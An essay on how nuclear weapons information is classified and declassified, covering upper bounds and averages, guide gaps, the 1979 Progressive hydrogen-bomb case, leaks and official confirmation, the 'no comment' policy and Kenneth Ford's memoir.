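The 1997 panel's best example concerns the radiation that nuclear weapons give off, which reaches people who work or sleep close to them, usually sailors. The guidance allowed officials to state one total dose at one distance from the weapon. If that figure is an upper bound, anyone can use it to evaluate the greatest possible health risk at that distance. Officials withheld finer measurements, such as the dose in each direction, because a reader might deduce from them which way the warhead was pointing inside its casing. The panel recommended releasing the directional doses for a particular device only if its orientation had already been declassified.

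The directional doses are withheld because of what they imply about something else, so a reviewer who asked only whether a radiation dose is dangerous knowledge would get the wrong answer. The single bound also has a drawback for the sailors, since those whose bunks get very little radiation see the same figure as those whose bunks get the most. The panel thought one number had been enough so far, but accepted that a fuller description of the hazard might become desirable.

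A similar device is the "not to exceed" value. The panel thought there was usually little or no risk in revealing how much of a hazardous material a weapon type contained. Where the exact quantity did need protection, officials could publish an upper limit, which people could use to estimate the environmental damage from a hypothetical accident. Similarly, a bank might tell its insurer that the vault never holds more than two million dollars. The insurer can plan for the worst loss, but a burglar who sees the letter does not learn how much is in the vault on a given night.

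Someone has to choose the bound. A bound only slightly above the true figure reveals that figure, but one far above it may frighten the neighbors and lead planners to prepare for an accident that could never happen.

Averages also hide detail. The panel generally saw little risk in estimates that outsiders might make from plant-wide averages, as long as the details of how weapons used the materials stayed protected. An average hides less when it combines fewer values. You can't tell much about a manager's pay from the average salary at a large bank, but in an office of two people, each could use the average to work out the other's salary.

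Part 1045 uses ranges in a similar way. It presumes that the government may give the explosive force of a past nuclear test as a range. The top of one sample range is more than seven times the bottom.

The problem is hardest when only precision is at issue. Manley described a physical quantity whose published value, from before the project, was good to about ten percent, while the project's own value was good to two percent. He thought debates about how much accuracy to allow were often fruitless, but the German physicists' wartime error shows that they were not trivial.

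Giving a coarse value instead of an exact one works best when honest users mainly need to know the worst case, as safety planners often do. The coarse value is much less useful to an engineer who needs the exact one to make something work, which is largely why weapons information is coarsened.

### What silence in a guide means

No guide covers every case. Suppose the bank's annual report mentions that the time lock "opens shortly before the staff arrive." The bank's table covers the lock's existence and its exact hours, but this sentence falls between the two. The clerk could refuse it because no entry allows it, or consider how much it would help a burglar.

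Reviewers ran into this problem within weeks of starting work in 1946. According to Quist, the Army insisted on applying the guide "rigidly" and would not allow publication of any item that the guide did not specifically identify as unclassified. Several of the scientists thought this defeated the guide's purpose, which was to give broad guidance and leave the details to reviewers.

Manley, one of those reviewers, wrote to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, on July 11. He argued that a guide could be either a body of law that covered every possible point, which anyone could apply without a scientific background, or a real guide, giving "the basis for the consistent application of the judgment of competent individuals." Nichols's deputy replied eleven days later that reviewing scientific documents would always require "a high degree of professional competence."

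The deputy's reply was too narrow to settle the matter in the scientists' favor, although Quist treats it as doing so. In the passage Quist quotes, the deputy said that reviewers needed their competence to determine whether a document met the guide's definition of releasable information. That allows judgment about what an entry means, but it does not clearly let a reviewer release something when no entry applies. The scientists did gain influence through a committee of four senior reviewers. Groves set out its duties at the end of July, with Manley responsible for weapons, and by October its members could recommend changes to the guides themselves.

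Under the Army's reading, authors can predict the result, two reviewers will usually agree, and a tired or inexperienced reviewer is less likely to release something dangerous. Its drawbacks mostly affect new work, because the people who write a guide cannot list results that nobody has obtained yet. A longer guide would help, but Manley pointed out that officials cannot define exactly what is secret "without making undesirable revelations in the definition itself," which is one reason guides may have to be secret too.

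The scientists' reading copes better with surprises, but it needs expert reviewers, who are scarce. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. Authors probably submitted papers they expected to pass, so the high rate doesn't show that the reviewers were careless. Still, many reviewers were scientists from the project's own laboratories, and scientists generally want science published. Manley admitted that although reviewers agreed on a "central core" of secrets, the width of the protected area around it depended on individual opinion. Experts can also miss sensitive information outside their specialty. Quist notes that a reviewer who knows reactors may not recognize a stray piece of weapon information in a reactor report.

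Manley's article also shows what can happen when people have to use judgment with hardly any guidance. By 1950 a technical paper followed a fairly well defined route, and the Director of Classification released or withheld it for reasonably definite reasons. A general article by a project employee about atomic weapons and public policy had no such route. In the course Manley described, the article was first checked for secrets. As many as ten offices and divisions could then comment on it, followed by the commissioners, several outside committees, the Defense and State Departments and finally the President. The article might then appear, he wrote, "if it has not expired along the route." Manley had been through the system as an author and was clearly writing with humor, but he insisted that the course was real. Each office could object, and none had a written standard for when to stop.

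The Atomic Energy Commission partly avoided the problem in 1948 by listing fields of research that were unlikely to produce secrets. Laboratories still needed permission to treat particular work as unclassified, but once they had it, their directors could release reports without sending them through the declassification system. Within those fields, information that the rules did not mention could now be published. By Manley's figures, about 60 percent of the 1,250 papers that the Commission's program released in 1949 went out without central review.

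Part 1045 has another rule for items that guidance doesn't cover. If a reviewer can find no guidance for an item that may be Restricted Data, the reviewer must protect the document as at least Secret and refer the item upward, and only the Director can decide. Before 2018 the minimum was Confidential, but the department raised it because most Restricted Data is Secret. So the Army's reading applies until the Director decides, and something closer to the scientists' reading applies when the Director weighs the criteria. This gives more consistent results than leaving each gap to whichever reviewer finds it, and the Director's answer can go into the next edition of the guide. The drawback is that an author who may have written nothing secret has to wait for one office to decide.

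## When published pieces add up to a secret: the Progressive case

A reviewer with a classification guide checks a document item by item. Every item may pass even if the document as a whole reveals something that no single item does. Suppose a bank's newsletter mentions when the guard takes his lunch, the alarm company posts its maintenance days online, and the town announces when it will close the street for cash deliveries. None of these notices would worry the bank's manager on its own, but a burglar who combined them could pick a time when the vault was full, the alarm was off and the guard was out.

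A *compilation* here is a set of public items that may reveal more together than any one does alone. Officials have argued for decades about whether they can classify a compilation.

### Whether a collection can be secret

Quist distinguishes two kinds of compilation in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter of his 1993 volume on classification principles. In the first, the compiler only gathers and arranges existing information. A clerk who knew nothing about the subject could make an alphabetical directory, a table of road mileages or a list of report titles. In the second, the compiler adds something of substance by selecting the reliable figures from many doubtful ones, or by commenting on their accuracy, as the editors of technical handbooks and scientific reviews do.

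Quist thinks officials should never classify the clerk's kind of compilation if all its parts are unclassified. He relies on a rule in several Energy Department guides that nobody may divide classified information so finely that every piece is unclassified. If someone cuts a secret photograph into jigsaw pieces, at least one piece has to stay secret, so properly unclassified pieces cannot form a secret picture. If they seem to, someone made a mistake earlier, and the remedy is to classify one of the pieces. In the bank example, the manager should have kept the guard's lunch hour out of the newsletter. When officials judge an item, they should therefore assume that its reader is an expert who knows everything already released on the subject.

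This requires officials to foresee every inference an expert might draw. It also works only for pieces they control, and the bank's manager does not control the town's notices. Quist also argues that releasing one unclassified item does no damage, so releasing any number of them does none either. This argument is weaker because it assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage each item does alone, when the dispute is about whether items can together do harm that none does alone.

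Some officials instead classify a list once it is nearly complete. One guide that Quist cites treated single inventory reports of communications security equipment as unclassified but a "substantially complete" listing as classified. He objects that nobody can say how many items make a list substantially complete. In a hypothetical he borrows from a colleague, the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, so a reviewer has to guess about a list of 23, or of 499. Choosing a cutoff is also an original classification decision, which most reviewers have no authority to make.

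Judges have been more willing than Quist to accept that a collection of unclassified facts can be secret. In 1982 an appeals court let the Army withhold the readiness ratings of its 168 major combat units, although an Army regulation appeared to treat any single unit's rating as unclassified. The lower court had ordered the ratings' release, noting that different people could request them one unit at a time.

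When a compiler has added something of substance, Quist applies the ordinary rules. The compilation is classified if the addition is secret in itself, or if the addition and the older material are secret when combined. Identifying the addition is the hard part. A writer who reads a dozen conflicting accounts and prints the right one may have added only a choice, but knowing which account to choose might be very useful to a foreign weapons program.

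### From the draft to the dismissal

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of around 40,000. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and managing editor, Samuel Day, commissioned an article on nuclear secrecy from Howard Morland, a freelance writer and antinuclear activist with a degree in economics. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) recalls that he had first wanted a picture of a hydrogen bomb for a slide show, with the manufacturer's logo on each main part. He noticed that published accounts of the bomb contradicted one another, and spent some months working out the rest of the design. He also visited weapons plants and interviewed employees with the Energy Department's permission, usually telling them who he was and what he was doing. He had no security clearance and no access to classified documents, though someone may have accidentally told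 him a secret.

According to federal judge Robert Warren's ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the department received the article on February 27, 1979, with a letter from Day asking it to verify the technical accuracy. Officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On March 2, Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary, told the editors that the department did not want to stop the whole article and offered to help rewrite the secret portions so that the rest could appear. *Scientific American* had accepted cuts in similar circumstances in 1950. *The Progressive* refused the offer, and its lawyer announced on March 7 that it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order.

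The government sued the next day. On March 9 Warren issued a temporary restraining order, and on March 26, after a hearing, he replaced it with a preliminary injunction to last until the court decided the case. He heard no witnesses and relied on sworn written statements, many of them secret. Morland and the editors had declined security clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they had read.

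The injunction stopped one magazine, but other people went on publishing. Several scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, worried that the government was revealing information in its own court papers. The department classified their letter, and a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it in June. Seven newspapers printed it in all, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The defense also told Warren that a researcher had found two detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren kept the injunction in place, holding that officials had declassified the reports by mistake and that this did not put them in the public domain. His opinion was classified, and the defendants were not allowed to read it.

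The defendants also failed to speed up their appeal. In *Morland v. Sprecher*, decided on July 2, 1979, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to order a faster hearing because the defendants had waited too long to ask and had taken nearly three months on their own brief. The justices did not consider whether the injunction was lawful.

In August another amateur, a California programmer named Charles Hansen who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to Senator Charles Percy explaining what he had worked out about the hydrogen bomb. The *Madison Press Connection* printed his letter on September 16, and the government then moved to drop its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's published entry for October 1 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the outcome as "DISMISSED." Morland's article appeared unaltered in the November issue. A month later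 he published corrections, based partly on material that the lawsuit had brought to light.

### Prior restraint and the Pentagon Papers

A *prior restraint* is an order that forbids publication in advance. Readers can't judge the banned text for themselves, as they could if the government prosecuted the writer after publication, so they have to trust the people who imposed the order. American courts therefore apply a heavy presumption against prior restraints. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed a few exceptions, such as orders against publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

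In 1971 the government tried to use that exception to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. It lost six to three. The justices in the majority gave different reasons, but Justice Potter Stewart supplied the test that people argued over in 1979. Under that test, the government could block material only if publishing it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

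Warren saw three differences between the cases. The Pentagon Papers concerned events three to twenty years in the past. In 1971 the government had given no convincing reason why publishing them affected national security, except that it might cause some embarrassment. In 1979 the government could point to a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act, with its provisions against disclosing Restricted Data. Warren called this last difference the "most vital."

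James Goodale, a lawyer and executive vice president of the New York Times Company, had disputed three days before the hearing that the statute covered publication. The Act applies to anyone who "communicates, transmits, or discloses" Restricted Data, and that list does not include "publish". Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that the government had relied on very similar wording in the Espionage Act in 1971, and that the trial judge had found that Congress deliberately left publication out. Goodale had an obvious interest in the question, and he admitted that he had not researched the history of the Atomic Energy Act. Warren replied only that he was convinced the words included publishing in a magazine. In ordinary English he was surely right, since a magazine that prints a secret has disclosed it. But Goodale had a fair point that Congress can write "publish" when it means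 to restrict the press.

Warren also concluded that he could have issued the injunction without any statute, so it had to satisfy Stewart's test. His findings do not fit that test well. In one, he wrote that publication "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed to obtain a hydrogen bomb. Four findings later, he wrote that it "will result in" direct and immediate damage because it would speed those countries up. He did not explain why he changed "could" to "will," or why speeding up a weapons program that would take years counted as immediate damage.

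### Warren's reasoning and the replies to it

Much of Warren's decision depends on the idea that a synthesis can be new even if its parts are not. The defendants argued that any diligent person could find the information. The government answered that the article had a core nobody had published before, and that much of the danger lay in presenting certain ideas together for the first time. Warren accepted both of the government's claims. He found some concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and wrote that even where the parts were public, the author had needed skill to recognize what was relevant, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the force of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

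One reply was that no special skill was required. The magazine reprinted extracts from the sworn statements in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. In one, a member of the editorial board of an international fusion journal swore that a person with "an unexceptional knowledge of physics" could deduce the basic principles from public information. Goodale wrote more broadly that every invention combines facts in the public domain, so on the government's theory any new idea about atomic weapons would become government property as soon as someone had it.

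Goodale was right about how far the theory reaches, and under the born secret doctrine that reach is roughly what Congress intended. But he did not show that Morland had added nothing. If inventions are combinations of public facts, then some such combinations are very valuable. By Quist's distinction, Morland's article clearly added substance, because he had chosen between conflicting accounts and filled gaps. The better objection is that the information may not have been protectable. Warren credited Morland with unusual skill, but Morland had taken only a few college science courses. If he could do this work in months, a government laboratory presumably could too.

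Warren worried that a medium-sized country might use the article to avoid approaches that don't work and so develop a hydrogen bomb faster. As an example of how a mistake can persist, he cited a group of French physicists in the late 1930s whose elementary oversight went unnoticed by other nuclear physicists for about a year. He thought the article was "probably not" a "do-it yourself" guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and a group of imaginative scientists and technicians. He accepted that other countries might get the bomb eventually, but thought the delay could matter greatly, and gave the example of Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which arrived too late to affect the outcome of the war.

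This is a careful version of the argument for delay, and uplift to states is the right thing to ask about if individuals cannot use the information. The defendants replied that other nations already had the information or could get it. They also believed, as Morland later explained, that any lasting agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons would have to control materials. Morland carried a copy of a 1970 report by a Defense Department task force, which judged that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years. That general estimate doesn't show how much time this article would have saved anyone, and Warren never said how much time he expected a country to gain.

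He was firmest on whether the public needed the details, finding "no plausible reason" why people had to know how to build a hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. In effect he set a threshold of detail. The magazine could attack government secrecy and the bomb itself as long as it left out the disputed technical passages.

The defendants gave two answers. Morland said that ordinary citizens needed the information to form opinions about nuclear weapons, and he has since argued that insiders used the secret as a kind of password, so that "If you didn't know it, your opinion didn't count." Knoll said that publication would itself show that the system of secrecy was ineffective. Knoll's answer is stronger. People can form a view on how many bombs the country should have, or which companies should make them, without understanding how a bomb works. But Morland's subject was secrecy, and he claimed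 that an outsider with little training could discover the government's most closely guarded idea. Readers of a censored version would have had to take his word for it. The lawsuit did more to persuade readers than the technical passages could have, since few of them could judge whether the physics was right.

Finally, Warren compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." Legislators or a higher court could reverse the first mistake, but nobody could undo the deaths caused by the second. He called this the "disparity of risk."

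The defendants objected that the feared harm was surmise, and that surmise could not justify a prior restraint in peacetime. Writing out Warren's comparison makes their objection clearer. Let L be the loss from a nuclear catastrophe, C the injunction's harm to free speech, and p the probability that the injunction prevents such a catastrophe. The injunction is then worthwhile if p × L is greater than C. Warren showed that L is far larger than C, which nobody disputed, but said little about p. If L is the death of everyone, almost any p above zero is enough, and a judge could use the same argument to ban any text with some remote connection to nuclear war.

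The value of p also depends on what everyone else does, because p is the part of the danger that the injunction removes. It is close to zero if another newspaper will print similar information anyway, and one had done so by September.

Warren's point about correcting mistakes does at least give an unsure judge good reason to order a short pause while the facts become clearer, because a magazine can print a withheld article later but nobody can withdraw a published secret. That would justify the March 9 restraining order better than it justifies an injunction that lasted until September, especially when Warren chose not to question the experts whose statements contradicted one another.

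### Hans Bethe and Ray Kidder on what was public

Two of those experts, Hans Bethe and Ray Kidder, questioned each other in ten letters between April and the summer of 1979. Bethe, who wrote the 1950 *Scientific American* article, said in a sworn statement for the government that year that the public literature did not reveal the concepts Morland described, and Warren cited him prominently. Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore who became the defense's main expert, thought Bethe had signed without seeing all the evidence. Some of the letters were classified. Nobody submitted them to the court, and outsiders did not know of them until 1999. Morland (2002) published the full set in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*.

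Kidder sent Bethe a small collection of documents, mostly published articles, and argued that together they showed there was hardly any secret left. Bethe reviewed each one and found that none gave the secret away. He allowed that a foreigner who put two of them together might get the idea, but would have to be "very astute." He added that the most creative scientists do not usually read very much.

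Kidder replied on May 1 that they agreed about what each document contained but disagreed about whether anyone would collect the documents in one place, and what that person could then deduce. The answer depended on who was looking. Kidder imagined a study group set up by a country that could already build an ordinary atomic bomb and seriously wanted a hydrogen bomb. The group would include good physicists and would search the literature systematically, perhaps by computer. He put the chance that it would miss the articles or fail to understand them at nil. He wrote that if the secret was as important as three cabinet secretaries had sworn, nobody could assume that foreign governments would look for it amateurishly.

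Bethe agreed that Kidder had found the source of their disagreement, and that some governments would set up a competent group. But he now argued that many countries that could build such weapons were not seriously interested in doing so, and that an article making the task look feasible might change that. He conceded that the existing disclosures were relevant, but compared them to a slow leak and the article to a "blow-out." He also doubted that foreign spies could repeat Morland's research, because American officials would not have let them tour the plants.

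Some outside evidence supports each man. George Rathjens, an MIT political scientist who saw Morland's draft and urged the magazine not to publish it, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. That favors Bethe, although a class exercise is a much smaller effort than a state program. Hansen's letter favors Kidder, because Hansen was an amateur and had not seen Morland's article. But Hansen had received a copy of the Argonne scientists' letter, so he did not work entirely from older sources, and his design was not as good as Morland's. Kidder also already knew the answer when he judged the documents, which makes a puzzle look easier than it is.

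Bethe's last letter is a short undated note. He still disagreed with Kidder about France, whose slow progress toward a hydrogen bomb he had taken as a sign that the idea was hard to find. On two of the published articles he wrote, "you are right." Kidder believes Bethe was conceding that the secret had been public for years, but Bethe may have been conceding less. In the letter Bethe was answering, Kidder had said only that one of those articles referred readers to a more explicit source and that the other included something an official classification guide listed as secret. Bethe could have accepted both points and still thought, as he wrote in June, that secrecy was a first line of defense worth keeping "as long as that is feasible."

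Kidder had the better argument on the narrower question of what a determined government could have found, since a state that can build an atomic bomb can also search the published literature. Bethe's worry about encouraging undecided governments is harder to dismiss, but the lawsuit had already made it known worldwide that an economics graduate had found the secret.

### The attempt at a settlement

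The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of the country's Nobel laureates, wanted to keep the dispute out of court. Its director, Jeremy Stone, argued in a brief to Warren that the case endangered both press freedom and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The federation expected similar conflicts over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, a method of joining genetic material from different sources. It thought such a technology might produce means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

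Warren was impressed. On March 26 he adjourned until two o'clock and asked the parties to consider a panel of five mediators, with two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a respected lawyer or retired judge as chair. The panel would have ten days to work on the disputed deletions. If either side refused, or if mediation failed, he would issue the injunction. The parties did not agree to mediate, and he issued it that day.

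These terms gave the government little reason to compromise, because it would get its injunction if the talks failed. Mediation was also poorly suited to the dispute, because the terms were meant to settle which passages to delete, and the editors objected to the government deleting anything.

After the injunction, the Federation of American Scientists made a second proposal, that the court bring the scientists together to write a memorandum of what they agreed and disagreed about. Warren had earlier rejected a panel of expert witnesses because he thought it would only multiply opinions. The letters between Bethe and Kidder suggest that he was too pessimistic. By the fifth letter, the two men had agreed on what they disagreed about, and Bethe wrote that without the legal proceedings they "might even come to some agreement on middle ground." A memorandum like that would have shown Warren that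 the factual dispute was mainly about who might be searching the literature and how hard, though it would not have settled the constitutional question.

### What the case left undecided

No appeal court ruled on the merits. The Supreme Court dealt only with the timetable, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the injunction was valid. Warren's opinion, a trial judge's preliminary decision, remains the only ruling on whether the government can use the Atomic Energy Act to stop a publisher. Other courts may consider it but do not have to follow it, so nobody knows how they would apply the Act to a private researcher or to text an AI model has written.

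Both sides had something to be pleased about. The Progressive's editors claimed "a small but important victory in a continuing struggle" in *Wrestling with Leviathan*, and Morland later wrote that freedom of the press had prevailed. But he was able to publish because others had already done so, and the government kept a favorable opinion that no higher court had reversed. After the case, the Energy Department released a short statement about the disputed principle, and in September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the affair.

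Writing twenty-four years after the case, Morland concluded that time had shown the government's witnesses to be wrong about the harm of publication. He noted that the countries that acknowledged having hydrogen bombs were the same five as in 1979: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

Even then, the count of five depended on the word "acknowledged." India had announced in 1998 that it had tested a thermonuclear device, although many foreign experts doubted that it had worked as intended. North Korea has since announced two hydrogen bomb tests. Outside experts mostly disbelieved the first announcement, in January 2016, but many thought the second, in September 2017, was probably true because the explosion was so much more powerful. The count is therefore probably six now, and may be seven if India's device worked.

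North Korea's test does not vindicate Warren either. It came 38 years after the case, when other authors had already published far more than Morland had, and nobody has shown that his article contributed. Measuring the article's effect would require knowing when North Korea, or any other country, would have succeeded without it, and whether Hansen or someone else would have published the same ideas anyway. The countries that never tried to build a hydrogen bomb don't reveal the article's effect either. Kidder pointed out to Bethe that a reliable hydrogen bomb requires a series of nuclear tests, which can bring sanctions or even military attack. That risk may have deterred governments whatever they had read.

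The time that countries took between their first nuclear test and their first hydrogen bomb suggests, but doesn't prove, that ignorance of the principle wasn't the main obstacle. China needed less than three years in the 1960s, when the principle was still secret. France needed about eight and a half, somewhat less than the ten that Bethe remembered. North Korea took almost eleven years, from 2006 to 2017, even though it had decades of open literature. If ignorance of the principle had been the main obstacle, North Korea would probably have been the quickest. But it is also much poorer than France and was under heavy sanctions, which may explain why it took longer.

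Warren had reasoned that the information could not be easy to obtain, since only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American test. Morland used the same number to argue that publishing the information had been harmless. Both arguments assume that many other countries wanted a hydrogen bomb and would have built one if they had known how. If few wanted one, the number would have stayed near five whether or not the secret got out.

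The physicist Freeman Dyson had told Morland that "millions of people would suffer" because of the article, but he retracted this in his 1984 book *Weapons and Hope*. By then he thought that publication had taken the mystery out of weapons design, so first-rate scientists would no longer compete for glory in it. He also thought it was probably no coincidence that the number of countries with nuclear weapons had stopped growing, though Pakistan and North Korea have since acquired them.

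## Leaks, official confirmation and lists of secrets

Morland's article put the disputed idea about the hydrogen bomb into print but did not declassify it. Outsiders can find and publish a secret, and an official can then *confirm* it by giving some sign that the published claim is true. Declassification is a further step that only an official with the authority to release the information can take.

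Suppose a customer photographs the bank's vault and posts a correct guess of the lock's model online. The model is now public. If an employee replies "well spotted," the bank has confirmed it. If the manager then changes the entry in the bank's guide to "Unclassified," so that clerks can print the model in the annual report, the bank has declassified it.

These events can happen separately and in any order. The Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999), a public list of past decisions to release nuclear information, explains that news of a decision usually went only to the classification officers who needed it. An item could therefore be declassified and still be unknown to the public. A government can also confirm something through its actions. In *Declassifying Classified Information*, another chapter of his 1993 volume, Quist counts the bombing of Hiroshima as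 the first major declassification of atomic energy information, because it showed other countries that a fission weapon was possible.

A confirmation can help an adversary even if it contains nothing new. Suppose people online have named four equally plausible models for the vault's lock, and a burglar needs a week with each manual to find out whether it is the right one. He will need two and a half weeks on average, or one week if an employee confirms the model. But if he was already 95 percent sure of one model, he would need about 1.1 weeks on average, and the confirmation would save him less than a day. Official silence helps only by keeping readers uncertain, so it is much more useful when public accounts conflict than when they agree and are right.

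### Why a leak does not declassify anything

Under *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, the current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify Restricted Data. If the disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible," a senior Energy Department official considers whether to declassify the information.

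The principle dates from the first declassification guidance. In 1946 reviewers could release what the Smyth Report contained, but unapproved publication of a project secret did not authorize anyone to declassify or even repeat it. Quist describes a 1947 bulletin which added that, for certain topics, reviewers could not rely on anything released in a foreign country after March 30, 1946.

The main reason to keep leaked information classified is that declassifying it confirms it. The Department of Energy's 1997 panel thought leaked information might best stay classified if releasing it would "remove significant uncertainties" for even some potential adversaries. If officials declassified every accurate leak, readers would soon learn to distrust the leaks that officials did not declassify. Any employee could also get a secret declassified by leaking it.

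American courts have supported the government on this. According to Quist, one court held that information counts as declassified only if officials have disclosed it. Information can therefore remain legally classified after it has become publicly known. Quist quotes a description of such cases in which "the effect of its classification has been lost."

The exception for credible disclosures is consistent with the argument about doubt. Once a credible insider has published something, readers have little doubt left for officials to preserve by staying silent. The exception can still seem to reward the wrong people, since a trusted insider who breaks the rules is more likely to prompt declassification than an outsider who guesses correctly.

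### The "no comment" policy

The Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy of "no comment" under its first chairman, David Lilienthal. Wellerstein (2015) explains in *H-bomb headaches* that the Commission generally let outsiders speculate about secret subjects. It might privately appeal to an editor's patriotism, but it seldom threatened prosecution, partly because telling an outsider that he had hit on a secret would reveal one. Officials sometimes applied the policy clumsily, giving "no comment" on one paragraph of a text but not on another.

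The modern version is the Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), which applies to employees and contractors with access to classified information. It defines a comment as anything that would help someone without access locate classified information in open sources, or confirm that the information is classified or technically accurate. Staff may not tell outsiders that the department is reviewing a document, but they may give the results to the person who submitted it. Penalties for intentional confirmation range from administrative to criminal.

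The policy covers reading, collecting and citing publications as well as speech. Staff may read and keep ordinary published books and articles that contain secrets, as long as nothing on them is marked as classified. They may collect publications on a sensitive subject, but not only the ones that contain classified information, because the selection would reveal which ones contain it. They may cite a well-known book that is mostly unclassified if the reference doesn't point to the secret part, but they may not write "correct" in its margin.

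Silence can also give a secret away. If a bank spokesman dismisses three wrong guesses about the lock and says "no comment" to the fourth, he has confirmed it. The department warns its staff about this and suggests a reply like "We do not comment on this type of information." This works only if they also give that reply to harmless questions on the same subject. But staff who speak officially on a sensitive subject may comment on details they know are unclassified, and the more freely they do so, the more they reveal when they decline to comment.

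The department allows official exceptions for safety, public health and environmental reasons. Otherwise its staff often can't correct a false story, because if they routinely denied false stories, they would seem to confirm any story they refused to deny.

### One confirmed fact and no elaboration

After the *Progressive* case, the department confirmed the disputed principle in a one-sentence official statement, which Wellerstein reproduces. It begins "The fact that" and describes in general terms how a hydrogen bomb works. A note follows: "Any elaboration of this statement will be classified." Another statement he reproduces gives one general fact and then lists four particulars that it leaves out.

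By then there was little reason to stay silent about the general fact. Wellerstein thinks the lawsuit had appeared to validate Morland's account, which became the standard one. An official sentence at least gave staff something they could safely repeat. The Smyth Report had done the same in 1945, when the Manhattan Project's leaders expected their staff to be eager to talk.

The statement did not confirm Morland's details, so his readers still had to work out which were right. Morland himself had to correct some of them.

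The note works less well as a threshold of detail. Taken literally, it applies equally to a textbook explanation and an engineering drawing, since both elaborate on the statement. Wellerstein adds that the government itself has released much that amounts to elaboration, because nobody can sort such information into perfectly separate categories. Outsiders also elaborate freely, so in practice the note mainly restrains people who have had clearances.

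### Why a list of secrets can be a secret

Manley warned that an exact definition of a secret can reveal it, and some entries in a guide carry more of this risk than others. The lock model entry in the bank's guide gives away little because it names a subject without stating a fact. An entry reading "the fact that the lock opens early after a power cut: Secret" would give a thief the secret itself. Even cautious entries can help a thief who reads them together, because they show which parts of the vault the bank worries about. Entries in a technical project's guide may also show which of many possible approaches the project's owners thought worth protecting.

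This was why Tolman's committee advised in 1945 that declassifiers should receive only the parts of the guide they needed. Quist sees this as a continuation of the wartime practice of keeping each group's knowledge separate. The drawback is that reviewers can already miss secrets outside their specialty, and the parts of the guide that would warn them are withheld. The Code of Federal Regulations currently requires agencies to limit even unclassified Energy Department guides to people who need to know what is in them.

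The 1997 panel said officials should state classification policy "in a manner understandable by the public" and base classification on risks they could explain. This is consistent with the 1945 advice, because a policy can explain why a kind of information is dangerous while the guides keep the exact items secret.

But the public then has to trust officials to follow the policy. The panel identified 137 topics that needed stricter protection but left the list out of its public report. It also left out its summary of the topics it wanted to declassify, because officials had not yet approved their release. It admitted that it could often give its reasons properly only in classified arguments. Readers could judge its principles, but not whether any of the 137 topics deserved stricter protection.

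The department has published lists that reveal less. Its *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a 1996 booklet, helps government and industry staff spot nuclear secrets in unmarked documents. It includes words as ordinary as "Hiroshima," so a match means only that someone should look more closely. The 1999 list of released information reveals more, because many entries include notes in italics on what was still secret at the time. These notes show outsiders roughly where officials drew the line, although some were out of date.

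### Kenneth Ford's memoir

Kenneth Ford worked on the first hydrogen bomb as a graduate student from 1950 to 1952. He later taught physics and directed the American Institute of Physics. In his eighties he wrote *Building the H Bomb*, a mix of memoir, history and physics lesson. He submitted the book for review in July 2014 at the suggestion of a historian at the Energy Department.

*Hydrogen bomb physicist's book runs afoul of energy department*, a *New York Times* report by William Broad reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, says that an official wrote in August that the reviewers were "quite taken" with the manuscript but had some concerns. In November the department sent a list of 60 cuts, about 5,000 words or a tenth of the book. A classification officer had warned that Ford's discussion of design would "encourage emerging proliferant programs," meaning those of countries starting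 to seek such weapons.

Ford answered every item. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Kenneth Ford* (2015), he says that some passages concerned events before or after he had a clearance, that people who had held clearances had already published other material, and that some ideas were widely discussed. The department also wanted him to remove the size of the first test device, although one of its own laboratories had given him an unclassified photograph of the device next to a person and a jeep.

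He offered a few small changes, such as replacing "in fact" with "reportedly" in two places where he gave the force of a test explosion. The talks ended in January 2015 without agreement, and his publisher released the book electronically in March.

The department did not try to stop him. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* contrasts this with 1979, when the government went to court. It also points out that, however good Ford's scientific judgment was, the law leaves it to the department to decide what counts as Restricted Data. The department therefore still had some unused legal authority over the book. Wellerstein thought a prosecution was technically possible but very unlikely, since it would be a public relations disaster and would probably expose more sensitive information. Daniel (2025), in *Remembering Kenneth Ford (1926-2025)*,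 records that Ford published the book "mostly unchanged."

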